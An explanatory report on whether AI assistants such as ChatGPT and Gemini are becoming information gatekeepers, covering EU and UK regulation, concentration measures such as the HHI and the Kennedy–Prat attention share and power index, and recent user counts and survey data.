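# AI assistants as information gatekeepers: how fast use is concentrating and whether diverse sources still limit harm

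## What it means for an AI assistant to be a gatekeeper of information

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions in its own words. An AI search summary is an AI-written answer on a search results page; Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. Like editors, librarians, broadcasters and search engines before them, both stand between the public and the people who find things out, and both affect which information gets through. *Editorial Alignment* (2026), a study of editors' work at online encyclopedias, describes this editorial function shifting from professionals in accountable institutions to models that a few technology companies train and govern. Whether the shift makes assistants gatekeepers, and how much harm a bad gatekeeper could do, depends on what "gatekeeper" means.

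### One question, four routes

Suppose a shop owner rents out the apartment above her shop and hears that parliament has passed a new tenancy law. She wants to know whether it applies to a landlord with a single tenant.

Suppose she looks in a newspaper. Editors decide whether to cover the law, and a reporter decides whom to call and writes the story. She can see the paper's name, the byline and the people quoted, but not the housing lawyer the reporter never called or the paragraph on small landlords that an editor cut for length. Journalists who choose which stories to run, and in what order, act as what *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010), quoting another source, calls "surrogates or shortcuts" for choices that readers would otherwise make.

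With a search engine, software selects the sources. Wallace (2017) gives the example of PageRank, Google's ranking algorithm, which applies predefined criteria and so influences which news sites people can find. The pages themselves still come from others, in this case the housing ministry, a landlords' association and a law firm. The shop owner sees their names side by side and makes the final choice herself, though she can't tell why the association ranks above the ministry. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes classic search, which mainly sends people to publishers through links, from programs built on language models, which can answer directly, so people may never visit the publisher.

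An AI search summary puts such an answer above the old list. Google selects the sources for its summaries and its Gemini models write the text, according to *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Negreiro, 2025). The shop owner now reads a single paragraph. It may draw on both the ministry and the association, but she has to open their pages to learn whether they agreed.

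Finally she asks ChatGPT. It may search the web and write an answer that cites the pages it used, or it may answer only from patterns it learned in training on text that other people wrote. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ChatGPT does not always search, which is why the European Commission calls it a "hybrid service". A search gives the shop owner links to open. Without one, she has no list of sources, and if the model's training ended before parliament voted, the answer may describe the old law in the same assured tone. Unlike a newspaper, ChatGPT can fit its answer to her case if she mentions her single tenant. But nobody else sees her chat, so no other reader can correct a mistake in it, as any reader of a newspaper could by writing in.

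### Popular, or hard to go around

All four are information intermediaries, meaning people, firms or systems that select and pass on information made by others. An assistant that writes from the model alone is also one, since the tenancy law did not originate in the model, and so is a neighbor who forwards a link. A gatekeeper is an intermediary that many people rely on and cannot easily bypass, so its choices determine what they see.

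Laidlaw traces the gatekeeper metaphor to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 described a wife or mother as the gatekeeper of which foods reached the dinner table. For the internet, she borrows a list of gatekeeping acts from the information scholar Karine Barzilai-Nahon: selecting, channelling, shaping, manipulating and deleting information. Almost anyone online does some of these, including a man who deletes a rude comment from his family blog, so Laidlaw reserves special duties for gatekeepers whose control of information affects democratic discussion. That threshold suits her subject, legal responsibility for human rights, but it would miss much of what people ask assistants. A wrong answer can cost the shop owner money even though her question has nothing to do with democracy. Defining gatekeepers by people's reliance on them and the difficulty of going around them covers her case.

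Size alone does not. European law happens to contain one test of each kind, and ChatGPT has passed only the test of size. On August 31, 2026 the Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online services. The ground, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, was that ChatGPT had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. (OpenAI's own figure for the search function is 159.1 million.)

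The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a competition law, sets a different kind of test. A company counts as a gatekeeper under it if three things hold:

- it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market;
- it provides a listed type of service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users;
- its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU is presumed to be an important gateway, but the company may rebut that presumption. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the act, reports that the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail and Outlook.com. Both services are huge, but they run on open standards, so a business can reach a Gmail user from any other email service, and the Commission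 concluded that neither was an important gateway.

Assistants differ from email in this respect. If the shop owner asks only ChatGPT, the landlords' association reaches her only when ChatGPT draws on its page. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched", though they consider it a more demanding test than the one ChatGPT has passed. The act's list of services is also an obstacle because it does not mention generative AI. It does include "virtual assistants", defined as software that processes questions or commands and uses them to give access to other services or control devices. As of April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds, and the Commission was still considering whether some AI services belong in that category.

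Both publishers and readers can bypass an intermediary. Negreiro reports that publishers complained for some time that they could not keep their work out of AI Overviews without also losing their place in ordinary Google results. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers opt out without losing that place, and that Google will offer the controls worldwide. The same order requires Google to attribute publishers' content more clearly, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*. Opting out also has a drawback for readers, because each outlet that leaves means one fewer source for the summaries.

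The Competition and Markets Authority has proposed ways to help people choose their search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, most recently in *CMA strengthens proposals allowing people choice over their search service* (2026). Opening a rival assistant takes a few seconds, but habit can still be a barrier to switching. The Digital Markets Act's signs of a gatekeeper include "behavioural bias" that makes people less able to switch or to use several services side by side. A reader who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini avoids one company but still relies on an assistant, and she gains little if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

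### Three layers

"Concentration" can refer to three things here. Provider concentration is how much of the use of assistants goes to a few companies. Source concentration is how many of the pages that assistants cite or send readers to come from a few outlets. The third meaning concerns one person's mix of channels, or how much of what she learns comes through an assistant and how much through newspapers, television, colleagues or a lawyer. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, economists' usual measure of concentration, suits providers and sources, but the personal mix needs a different measure, attention share.

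The layers can point in opposite directions. Picture three towns with 100 landlords each, all of them asking about the new tenancy law.

| Town | Assistants in use | Sources behind the answers | Each landlord's channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 5, with 20 users each | 1 landlords' guide | The assistant only |
| Birchwood | 1, with 100 users | 20 outlets | The assistant only |
| Cedarville | 1, with 100 users | 20 outlets | Assistant, newspaper, radio and lawyer, in equal parts |

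Ashford has a competitive market in assistants, but if the guide gets the exemption for small landlords wrong, all five companies can deliver the same error to all 100 people. Competition there does limit an error that begins inside one assistant, which misleads only 20 people. In Birchwood, an error in one of the twenty outlets may well be outweighed by the other nineteen, but if the assistant misreads the exemption, everybody gets it wrong. The same misreading would also reach everybody in Cedarville, where it makes up a quarter of what each landlord hears. The other three quarters help only if the newspaper, the radio and the lawyer covered that exemption and the landlord notices that the accounts conflict.

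Only Cedarville gives each landlord a second opinion, but a regulator counting companies would prefer Ashford, and a publisher counting citations would prefer Birchwood.

### Two hard cases

When the shop owner types a question into a search box, as she has done for years, an AI summary appears above the links without her asking for it. She can easily scroll past it, so "reliance" seems too strong a word for her use of it. On those grounds, a summary looks like less of a gatekeeper than an assistant, which she has to open on purpose.

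But the summary is part of a search engine that, by Negreiro's figure, holds about 90 percent of its market. The two are hard to separate in EU law, because the Digital Markets Act counts a "direct answer" among search results, and the Commission holds Google's parent company, Alphabet, responsible for making AI Overviews comply with the act. Google also decides which questions get a summary. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter based on a survey in dozens of countries, notes that Google switches AI Overviews off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead. More contextual searches about the same events do get a summary. The search engine is therefore the gatekeeper here, with the summary as one of its tools, because it determines when readers see a reporter's own words and when they see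 a paraphrase.

Seeing an AI summary in Google search doesn't necessarily make someone a user of AI assistants, because people choose to use an assistant but see the summary by default. A count that combined the two groups would jump whenever Google changed a setting.

In the other case, an assistant quotes and links to twenty outlets but frames the quotations itself. This assumes better attribution than chatbots usually give, since *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that they rarely attribute the original source. The assistant still picks one sentence from each outlet, puts the sentences in order, and decides which to present as the rule and which as the exception. If it puts the exemption for small landlords first and the conditions for that exemption last, the shop owner may stop reading before reaching the conditions, even though all twenty quotations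 are accurate. Barzilai-Nahon calls this shaping, and diverse sources do not undo it, because the assistant does it after the sources have published.

There is some evidence that assistants can misrepresent sound material at this stage. ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* (2026) cites an October 2025 investigation by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, covering 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, in which popular assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. That rate may not hold for current models. The same article cites a small study in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but saw chatbots as "neutral". People who see chatbots as neutral have less reason to open the links.

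Unlike a newspaper page, however, an assistant can answer questions. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42 percent of those who get news from chatbots ask follow-up questions and 33 percent ask how reliable a news source is. But the assistant judging the source is itself in doubt. In the same survey, 35 percent also say they use chatbots because they compile stories from different outlets. These users want many sources but get them through one channel, which is Birchwood's arrangement. Such an assistant is a gatekeeper if many people rely on it and seldom look beyond it, even if it links to many sources.

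### What would count as dominant

The main reason for calm is the source diversity argument. People draw on many sources, and each supplies only a small part of what they learn. A biased or mistaken assistant therefore does little harm, because the other sources outweigh or correct it.

The source diversity argument depends on each person's mix of channels, so it weakens as assistants take up more of that mix. How close assistants are to dominance depends on how dominance is defined. They are dominant in reach once a majority of people use them at least weekly to get information. They are dominant as a main source once a large share of people get most of their information from them. "Large" has no natural cutoff, but the second standard is clearly more demanding. It is also the one that directly threatens the source diversity argument, because someone can ask an assistant something every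 week and still learn most things elsewhere.

Assistants are far from dominant in either sense for news. The Reuters Institute found that 10 percent of people across its markets used AI chatbots for news weekly in 2026, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that 1 percent called AI their main source of news. Those figures leave out much of what people ask assistants, such as the shop owner's question about her tenant, which she probably wouldn't count as looking for news.

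## How concentration and influence are measured

The Reuters Institute found that 10 percent of people used a chatbot for news in a given week and 1 percent call AI their main source. The first figure measures reach, the share of people who use a source at all, whatever else they use. The second comes closer to measuring influence, but a question about main sources allows only one answer, so it misses a source that supplies, say, a third of what somebody learns. Economists have more exact measures for both. They developed them to judge mergers and media owners, so applying them to assistants takes some care.

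### Concentration in a market

A company's market share is its portion of all sales or use in a market, so market shares add up to 100 percent. Reach figures can add up to more, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts toward the reach of each.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, or HHI, measures market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If three assistants held 60, 30 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI would be 3,600 + 900 + 100, or 4,600. Squaring gives the biggest companies extra weight, so the leader in this example accounts for 78 percent of the score with 60 percent of the market. A market with only one company would score 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny companies would score close to zero.

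An HHI of 4,600 is hard to interpret, so researchers often divide 10,000 by the HHI to get an effective number of companies. Here the result is 2.2, which means this three-company market is about as concentrated as one with slightly more than two equal companies.

Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, calculated the HHI and the effective number of owners for news websites, using each owner's share of visits. In the 42 countries with the most reliable data, the median HHI was 1,715, or about 5.8 effective owners. Britain has 215 identified owners and Türkiye only 26, yet Britain's market is more concentrated (an HHI of 1,877 against 1,360) because the BBC gets 40 percent of the traffic.

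American regulators use the HHI to identify potentially harmful mergers. The Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* defines a market as "highly concentrated" if its HHI is above 1,800. Five companies with equal shares give an HHI of 2,000, and six give 1,667. Regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The increase is twice the product of the merging companies' percentage shares, so a company with 20 percent that buys one with 5 percent adds 200 points. Some older studies use a threshold of 2,500, which regulators dropped when they rewrote the guidelines in 2023. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was still using the 2023 version for mergers involving AI in January 2026.

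An HHI also depends on what the researcher includes in the market. Carragher's figure for the United States falls by three quarters when large platforms, which are not news outlets, are excluded. Researchers calculating an HHI for assistants must similarly decide whether Google's AI search summaries compete in the same market as ChatGPT.

### Why equal audiences can hide unequal influence

Even a perfect count of customers leaves out what else each customer uses. Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, give the example of a country with 15 million voters, where circulation figures show 5 million reading newspaper A, television ratings show 5 million watching channel B, and an internet survey shows 5 million following website C. These figures would be the same whether every voter had exactly one source or the same 5 million people used all three and the other 10 million got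 no news at all, because each figure comes from a separate dataset that covers one medium.

Telling them apart requires data on every source each person uses. Kennedy and Prat use such data to calculate each source's attention share. For one person, this is 1 divided by the number of sources she uses, or zero if she does not use that source. The source's attention share in the whole population is the average across everyone.

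The main example divides voters into three equal groups. Group A's only source is one television channel. Group B watches a different channel and reads a newspaper. Group C reads another newspaper and two news websites.

| Source | Who uses it | Reach | Share of its own medium | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | Group A, as its only source | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Channel 2 | Group B, as one of two | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
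| Newspaper 1 | Group B, as one of two | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Newspaper 2 | Group C, as one of three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Website 1 | Group C, as one of three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Website 2 | Group C, as one of three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

The six sources have the same reach and market share but differ in the last column. Channel 1 has all the attention of a third of the voters, or 1/3. Channel 2 has half the attention of a third of the voters, or 1/6. Newspaper 2 has a third of the attention of a third of the voters, or 1/9. A viewer in Group A who hears something false on Channel 1 has no other source to correct it, while a reader in Group C has two other sources that might.

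Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, uses a related measure called the share of references, which covers every medium at once. It asks people which news sources they use and how often, adds up all the mentions, and works out each provider's percentage. But if everyone in the six-source country used their sources equally often, each source would get one mention in six, and Channel 1 would again look like all the others. People who follow a lot of news also count for more because they supply more of the mentions, whereas attention shares count everyone equally. The choice of measure can change whether the HHI exceeds the American threshold. Six equal shares give an HHI of 1,667, which is below the threshold, while the attention shares in the table give 2,037, which is above it.

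Regulators have had to choose between these ways of looking at a market. Prat describes one case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. Murdoch's News Corp already owned two British newspapers. The European Commission looked at prices and competition and approved the deal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at who controlled the news, using a survey of people's sources across all media, and advised that the merger should go ahead only if Fox sold Sky News. Sky had about 6 percent of the country's attention to news and News Corp about 3 percent. By the American formula, combining those shares adds only 36 points to the HHI, far below the 100 that would count as significant.

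### From attention to votes

It isn't obvious how much harm a source with an attention share of 1/6 could do, so Kennedy and Prat translate attention share into votes. They ask how large a lead a biased source could wipe out in an election between two candidates, A and B.

1. If all the news were unbiased, candidate B would win a share s of the vote.
2. A source with attention share a now puts all its weight behind candidate A. In the worst case, a fraction a of the voters follow it and vote for A.
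3. The remaining voters behave as before, which leaves B with (1 − a)s.
4. The source can just force a tie if (1 − a)s = 1/2. Solving for s gives s = 1/(2(1 − a)).
5. In an election with unbiased news, B's lead would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Putting in the value of s from the previous step gives 1/(1 − a) − 1, which simplifies to a/(1 − a).

This last expression is the power index, the largest vote margin that the source could overturn. Channel 1, with an attention share of 1/3, has an index of 1/2, so it could turn a 75–25 defeat for its candidate into a tie. Channel 2 has an index of 1/5, enough to offset a 60–40 defeat, and each of Group C's three sources has an index of 1/8, enough to offset a defeat of about 56–44. The index rises faster than the attention share and reaches its maximum of 1 once a source holds half of all attention, because B then cannot win even with every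 remaining vote.

For people who use several sources, the second step needs some explanation. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a simple one, in which a gullible voter follows the advice of one of her sources, picked at random. A biased source therefore persuades half of the people who use it and one other source.

Of course, not everyone is gullible. Suppose only a fraction v of voters are naive, meaning that they take the news at face value, while the rest see through the bias or switch to something else. The source then moves a fraction va of the electorate instead of a, and the index becomes va/(1 − va). Kennedy and Prat use this to ask how naive the public would have to be for a source to overturn a ten-point lead. For Channel 1 the answer is 3/11, or about 27 percent of voters. For Channel 2 the formula gives 6/11, or 55 percent, and for Group C's sources 9/11,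 or 82 percent. (The published table has 5/11 and 8/11 for the smaller sources, which does not match the paper's own equation.)

### What kind of ceiling this is

The power index is an upper bound. It measures what a source could do if nearly everything went its way, and makes no prediction about what its owner will do. The basic version rests on these assumptions:

- the owner cares only about getting one candidate elected, and ignores profit and reputation;
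- voters believe what they read and hear, and stay with the source after it becomes biased;
- other news organizations do not change their coverage in response;
- people divide their attention equally among the sources they use.

In one respect the simple formula, a/(1 − a), is too low to be a true ceiling, because it covers only the case where each voter remembers one news item. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) sets out the full theory, in which influence also depends on how many items people remember. Suppose a group of voters gets a quarter of its news from a source biased toward candidate A, while 60 percent of honest news items favor candidate B. All of the biased quarter and 40 percent of the rest favor A, which makes 55 percent of the items. If each voter remembers one item, A gets 55 percent of the group's votes. If each remembers hundreds, almost all of them notice that most of the news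 favors A, and A gets nearly all the votes.

If the biased source supplies only a tenth of the group's news, items that favor A fall to 46 percent. Voters who remember one item then give A 46 percent of their votes, but nearly all of those who remember hundreds choose B. So following the news closely protects people from a minor biased source but can make a bigger one more dangerous. For each group of voters, Prat's full worst case uses whichever assumption about memory is worse. In American data from 2012, it is roughly twice the simple index, though the ranking of companies barely changes. The simple index is therefore better for comparing sources than for stating the most harm any of them could do.

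Studies of real elections give much lower numbers. In *Can we measure media power?*, Prat calculates an index of 22 percent for News Corp, the owner of Fox News at the time, meaning it could in theory have reversed a 61–39 result. The article also cites an estimate that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. For the model to fit estimates like that one, about 91 percent of voters had to be immune to manipulation, and the power indices fell to around a tenth of their former size. Even then, News Corp had a 9 percent chance of deciding a presidential election. Prat also reviews research that found no effect on American elections when partisan newspapers opened or closed.

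### Attention in 36 countries

Kennedy and Prat applied the measure to a 2017 Reuters Institute survey in which more than 72,000 people in 36 countries ticked the news sources they had used in the past week. They grouped sources by owner. In the average country, the leading organization had an attention share of about 12 percent and, assuming everyone is naive, a power index of about 15 percent. Every country had at least one organization with 8 percent or more.

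The American results show why reach can mislead. Facebook reached 52 percent of the people surveyed and News Corp only 46 percent, but Facebook's attention share was 5.8 percent against News Corp's 10.4 percent because Facebook's users followed more other sources. The BBC's attention share, 25 percent, was one of the highest anywhere. By the formula, it could shift 1 percent of the vote if only about 8 percent of British voters were naive. Kennedy and Prat note that earlier research estimated that political messages persuade between 6 and 20 percent of people, so 8 percent is plausible. If 20 percent were naive, the typical leading organization, with 12 percent of attention, could overturn a margin of about 2.5 points, enough to decide a close race.

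No country in the study had an HHI above 1,800, even when Kennedy and Prat calculated it from attention shares, so their news markets look healthy by the standards of merger law. But an HHI measures competition across a whole market, and one large organization among many small ones can affect an election without raising the score much.

They also found that poorer and less educated people use fewer sources. Their model predicts about ten sources for a man with a high income and a graduate degree, and about six for a woman with a low income and no college degree. *Information inequality makes voters vulnerable to manipulation*, Kennedy and Prat's summary in the LSE Business Review, reports that college graduates in the top third of incomes use two more sources than high-school graduates in the bottom third, with other characteristics equal. In the United States, Britain and Australia, roughly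 one person in ten relied on a single source or none. The average therefore doesn't show people like those in Group A, and a source that is popular among them has more power than one would infer from its audience figures.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The survey was online, so it drew heavy internet users who follow more news than most, and it excluded anyone who had followed no news in the past month. The way a survey prompts people also matters. When Kennedy and Prat repeated the calculation with Ofcom's face-to-face interviews from 2016, the BBC's reach was almost the same (80 percent instead of 79), but its power index was 0.65 instead of 0.34. With nearly equal reach, a higher index means that BBC users named fewer other sources. A long on-screen menu may prompt people to tick more boxes.

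### Adding an assistant to the table

Suppose the people in Group C start asking an AI assistant about the news but keep using their newspaper and both websites. The assistant is then one of four sources for a third of the voters, so its attention share is 1/12 and its power index is 1/11. The attention share of each of the other three sources falls from 1/9 to 1/12. Even if every voter were naive, the assistant could not overturn a ten-point lead.

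Then Group C gradually drops the rest.

| What Group C uses | Assistant's reach | Assistant's attention share | Assistant's power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and three others | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/11 |
| Assistant and one other | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Assistant only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

By the last row, the assistant is as powerful as Channel 1. Its attention share is four times what it was and its index more than five times, yet it has gained no users. A company announcement about weekly users, or a survey of who has ever tried an assistant, would therefore show no change. Later estimates of when assistants could become dominant need figures for which sources people have given up, as well as for their use of assistants.

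An assistant can also gain attention by spreading widely. If all three groups added it and dropped nothing, it would be one of two sources for Group A, one of three for Group B and one of four for Group C. Its attention share would be 13/36, or about 36 percent, more than Channel 1 had at the start. That seems too high for something people might consult once a week, because the calculation assumes they divide their attention equally among their sources. Prat's essay offers a version that measures attention in hours. If a viewer in Group A watches five hours of news a week and spends half an hour with the assistant, the assistant gets 1/11 of her attention instead of half.

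Counting hours can understate an assistant's influence. A person may read an answer in one minute and skip three articles that would have taken her twenty minutes. The assistant then accounts for hardly any of her time, although it supplied everything she learned on the subject. Counting the questions she wanted answered, and where she got each answer, would probably be more accurate, but the surveys behind these studies did not collect this information.

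The vote formula doesn't apply to a question about tenancy law, but attention share does. Prat's essay gives a simpler way to calculate the fraction of people a source can mislead, which is to multiply the naive share by the attention share. In Cedarville, the assistant is one of each landlord's four sources, so its attention share is 1/4. If 40 of the 100 landlords are naive, meaning they take what they hear at face value, a wrong answer misleads ten of them. In Birchwood, where the assistant is everyone's only source, it misleads 40. The calculation assumes that a naive landlord picks one of her sources at random, and much of the dispute over the source diversity argument is about whether real people do this.

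### Whose attention is it?

In all these sums, the assistant counts as a source like any other. But suppose a reader gets her news only from an assistant that summarizes three newspapers each morning, drawing on each equally. There are at least three ways to divide her attention.

| Who gets the credit | Assistant | Each newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 1 | 0 |
| The newspapers | 0 | 1/3 |
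| All four equally | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Kennedy and Prat chose the first way for news aggregators such as Google News, which collect other outlets' stories. They reasoned that an aggregator can change its algorithm to favor certain kinds of news and, if nothing restrains it, can influence readers as much as a newspaper can. In a 2015 paper, Prat conceded that this may overstate the power of aggregators and understate that of the outlets that did the reporting. The choice mattered little at the time because aggregators had low scores anyway. Their argument is stronger for an assistant because it also decides how to word the story, whereas Google News mostly passed on other people's headlines.

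There is also a good case for crediting the newspapers. In evidence to Ofcom, the Media Reform Coalition, a British campaign group, quoted the Competition and Markets Authority's finding that traditional news providers still produce most of the news people consume online, whether or not it reaches them through an intermediary. If one of the three newspapers gets a court ruling wrong, the teacher will probably read the mistake in her summary, but a measure that credits only the assistant would count that newspaper's influence on her as zero.

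The third way is the worst, but a survey could easily produce it if the teacher ticked the assistant and every newspaper she remembered from the summaries. She would appear to have four sources, but everything she reads has passed through the assistant, so its influence over her is much greater than a quarter. The Media Reform Coalition raised this problem when Ofcom settled on its method, warning that including digital intermediaries could mean counting the same sources twice.

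The first two ways are each correct for a different kind of failure. If the assistant slants its summaries, it affects all of her news. If one newspaper slants its reporting and the assistant passes it on faithfully, that affects a third. These influences overlap, but attention shares must add up to 1, so a single table cannot show both. It makes more sense to calculate two tables. The first treats the assistant as the source, to judge the risk from the company that runs it. The second traces the assistant's answers back to the outlets behind them, which requires data on which outlets assistants cite. How concentrated those citations are is a separate question.

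Two tables also show when a second opinion is less independent than it looks. Suppose the teacher subscribes to one of the three newspapers and splits her time equally between it and the assistant. In the first table, each has half her attention. In the second, the newspaper has 2/3 (its own half plus a third of the assistant's half), and the other two have 1/6 each. Her subscription can help her catch the assistant's mistakes, but it helps less if the newspaper itself is wrong.

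The second table doesn't work when an assistant answers without searching the web, because neither the teacher nor a researcher can tell which outlets to credit. The assistant's half of her attention still counts in the first table, but it can't be assigned to any outlet in the second.

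## How many people use AI assistants and how fast the number grows

The companies that run assistants publish how many people use them, but not what else those people read. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 and had 100 million weekly users within a year, according to *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, an October 2026 comparison of company counts by The News in Data. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, and by late September OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to reach one billion by the end of 2025.

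The latest count, from early December, puts ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay. It comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg and also reports 900 million weekly users for February. ChatGPT took about half a year to grow from 900 million to 1 billion weekly users, then less than two months to reach 1.2 billion. Adam Fry of OpenAI pointed out the jump in an interview quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Some of the increase may come from students returning to school. OpenAI also called the September figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include people who use only its other products.

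| Assistant | Latest company count | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | December 2026 | Weekly users |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | October 2026 | Monthly users |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | May 2025 | Monthly users |
| Grok | 117 million | March 2026 | Monthly users |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced with its results on October 28 that the Gemini app had "over 1 billion" users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives earlier figures of 650 million a year before, more than 750 million at the end of 2025 and 950 million in July. Counting the latest figure as 1 billion, use grew 54 percent in a year but only about 5 percent in the last three months. Actual growth could be higher because Alphabet didn't give an exact number.

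Meta's figure is the oldest because the company has not given a total for Meta AI since May 2025. When Meta reported results in October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said instead that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a personal AI agent launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Anthropic does not publish a user count for Claude.

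### Why the counts do not compare

A monthly count includes everyone who used a product at least once in a month, so it is always at least as high as a weekly count of the same product. The gap depends on how often people use the product. If all of Gemini's billion monthly users opened it every day, its weekly count would also be a billion. If each opened it once a month, on a random day, about 7 in 30 would use it in a given week, and the weekly count would be about 230 million. The table above therefore can't show how far ChatGPT is ahead of Gemini.

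News reports sometimes omit this distinction. On July 30, 2026, Hess wrote that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users. AFP's headline a day later, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), did not specify whether these were weekly users.

Outside estimates avoid some of these problems. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, applies one method to every assistant. It estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 and Gemini had 662 million, according to The News in Data. Google announced 900 million for Gemini that month. Google can see activity on its own servers, but it also decides what counts as use. Sensor Tower estimates from outside and may miss some people who reach Gemini through other Google products. Outside estimates also differ in what they cover. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had 245 million monthly users in May, while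 Similarweb, a similar firm, estimated 157 million in August but counted only mobile apps.

Some assistants also started with an audience. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google put Gemini on Android phones, while ChatGPT's users mostly had to seek it out. An average of 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day. If one in a hundred of them tapped the Meta AI button once in a month, out of curiosity or by accident, that alone would give Meta AI about 36 million monthly users. Grok's figure may also count such users, since people can use it inside the social network X, and the stock-market filing behind the figure doesn't include the counting method. The News in Data, using the companies' figures, reports that Meta AI took 20 months to reach a billion monthly users and Gemini took about 41, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly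 users. But if Sensor Tower is right, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by May 2026, its 42nd month, so it reached that mark about as fast as Gemini.

### Pew's survey of February 2026

Surveys count people instead of accounts, and they can record what people use an assistant for. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey for the United States, conducted by the Pew Research Center, a polling institute. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23, 2026, 189 of them by phone and the rest online. They belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, about 3 percent of the people Pew originally approached answered the survey. Pew weights the answers to match the population, but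 people willing to join an online panel may still be more likely than others to try a chatbot.

In the survey, 49 percent of adults said they use AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in August 2024, but Pew changed the question in between. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone, "Do you ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back should have said yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the real increase was probably larger than 16 points. Asking everyone could have inflated the increase, but few of the people who had heard nothing about chatbots in 2024 are likely to have been using them.

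| How often | Share of all adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 4% | 8% |
| Several times a day | 12% | 25% |
| About once a day | 8% | 16% |
| Several times a week | 10% | 20% |
| Less often | 15% | 31% |
| Never | 51% | – |

Chatbot use varies most by age. Among adults under 30, 66 percent use chatbots, compared with 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those 65 and older. A third of adults under 50 use one daily. Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots at all, but 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women use them daily.

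Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41 percent of lower-income adults to 66 percent of upper-income adults. Kennedy and Prat found that poorer people follow fewer news sources, so the people who have taken up assistants fastest tend to have the most other sources to check them against. If assistants spread to people with lower incomes, a typical new user will have fewer such sources.

ChatGPT is well ahead of the other brands. Among all adults, 44 percent use it, compared with 24 percent for Gemini, 17 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent for Meta AI, 8 percent for Grok, 6 percent for Claude and 3 percent for Character.ai, an app for chatting with invented characters. Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT and half the sample about each of the others. The shares add up to far more than 49 percent because many people use several. Meta AI looks much smaller here than in Meta's worldwide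 count. WhatsApp is less popular in the United States than in many other countries, and some people who have tapped a Meta AI button may not think of that as using a chatbot.

Searching for information is the most common chatbot use that Gottfried and colleagues asked about. In their detailed results, 42 percent of all adults and 86 percent of chatbot users search this way, though some press reports have described the 42 percent as a share of chatbot users. About half of adults under 50 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20 percent of those 65 and older. Only 13 percent of adults use chatbots to get news, while 20 percent use them for medical advice and 38 percent of employed adults use them for work.

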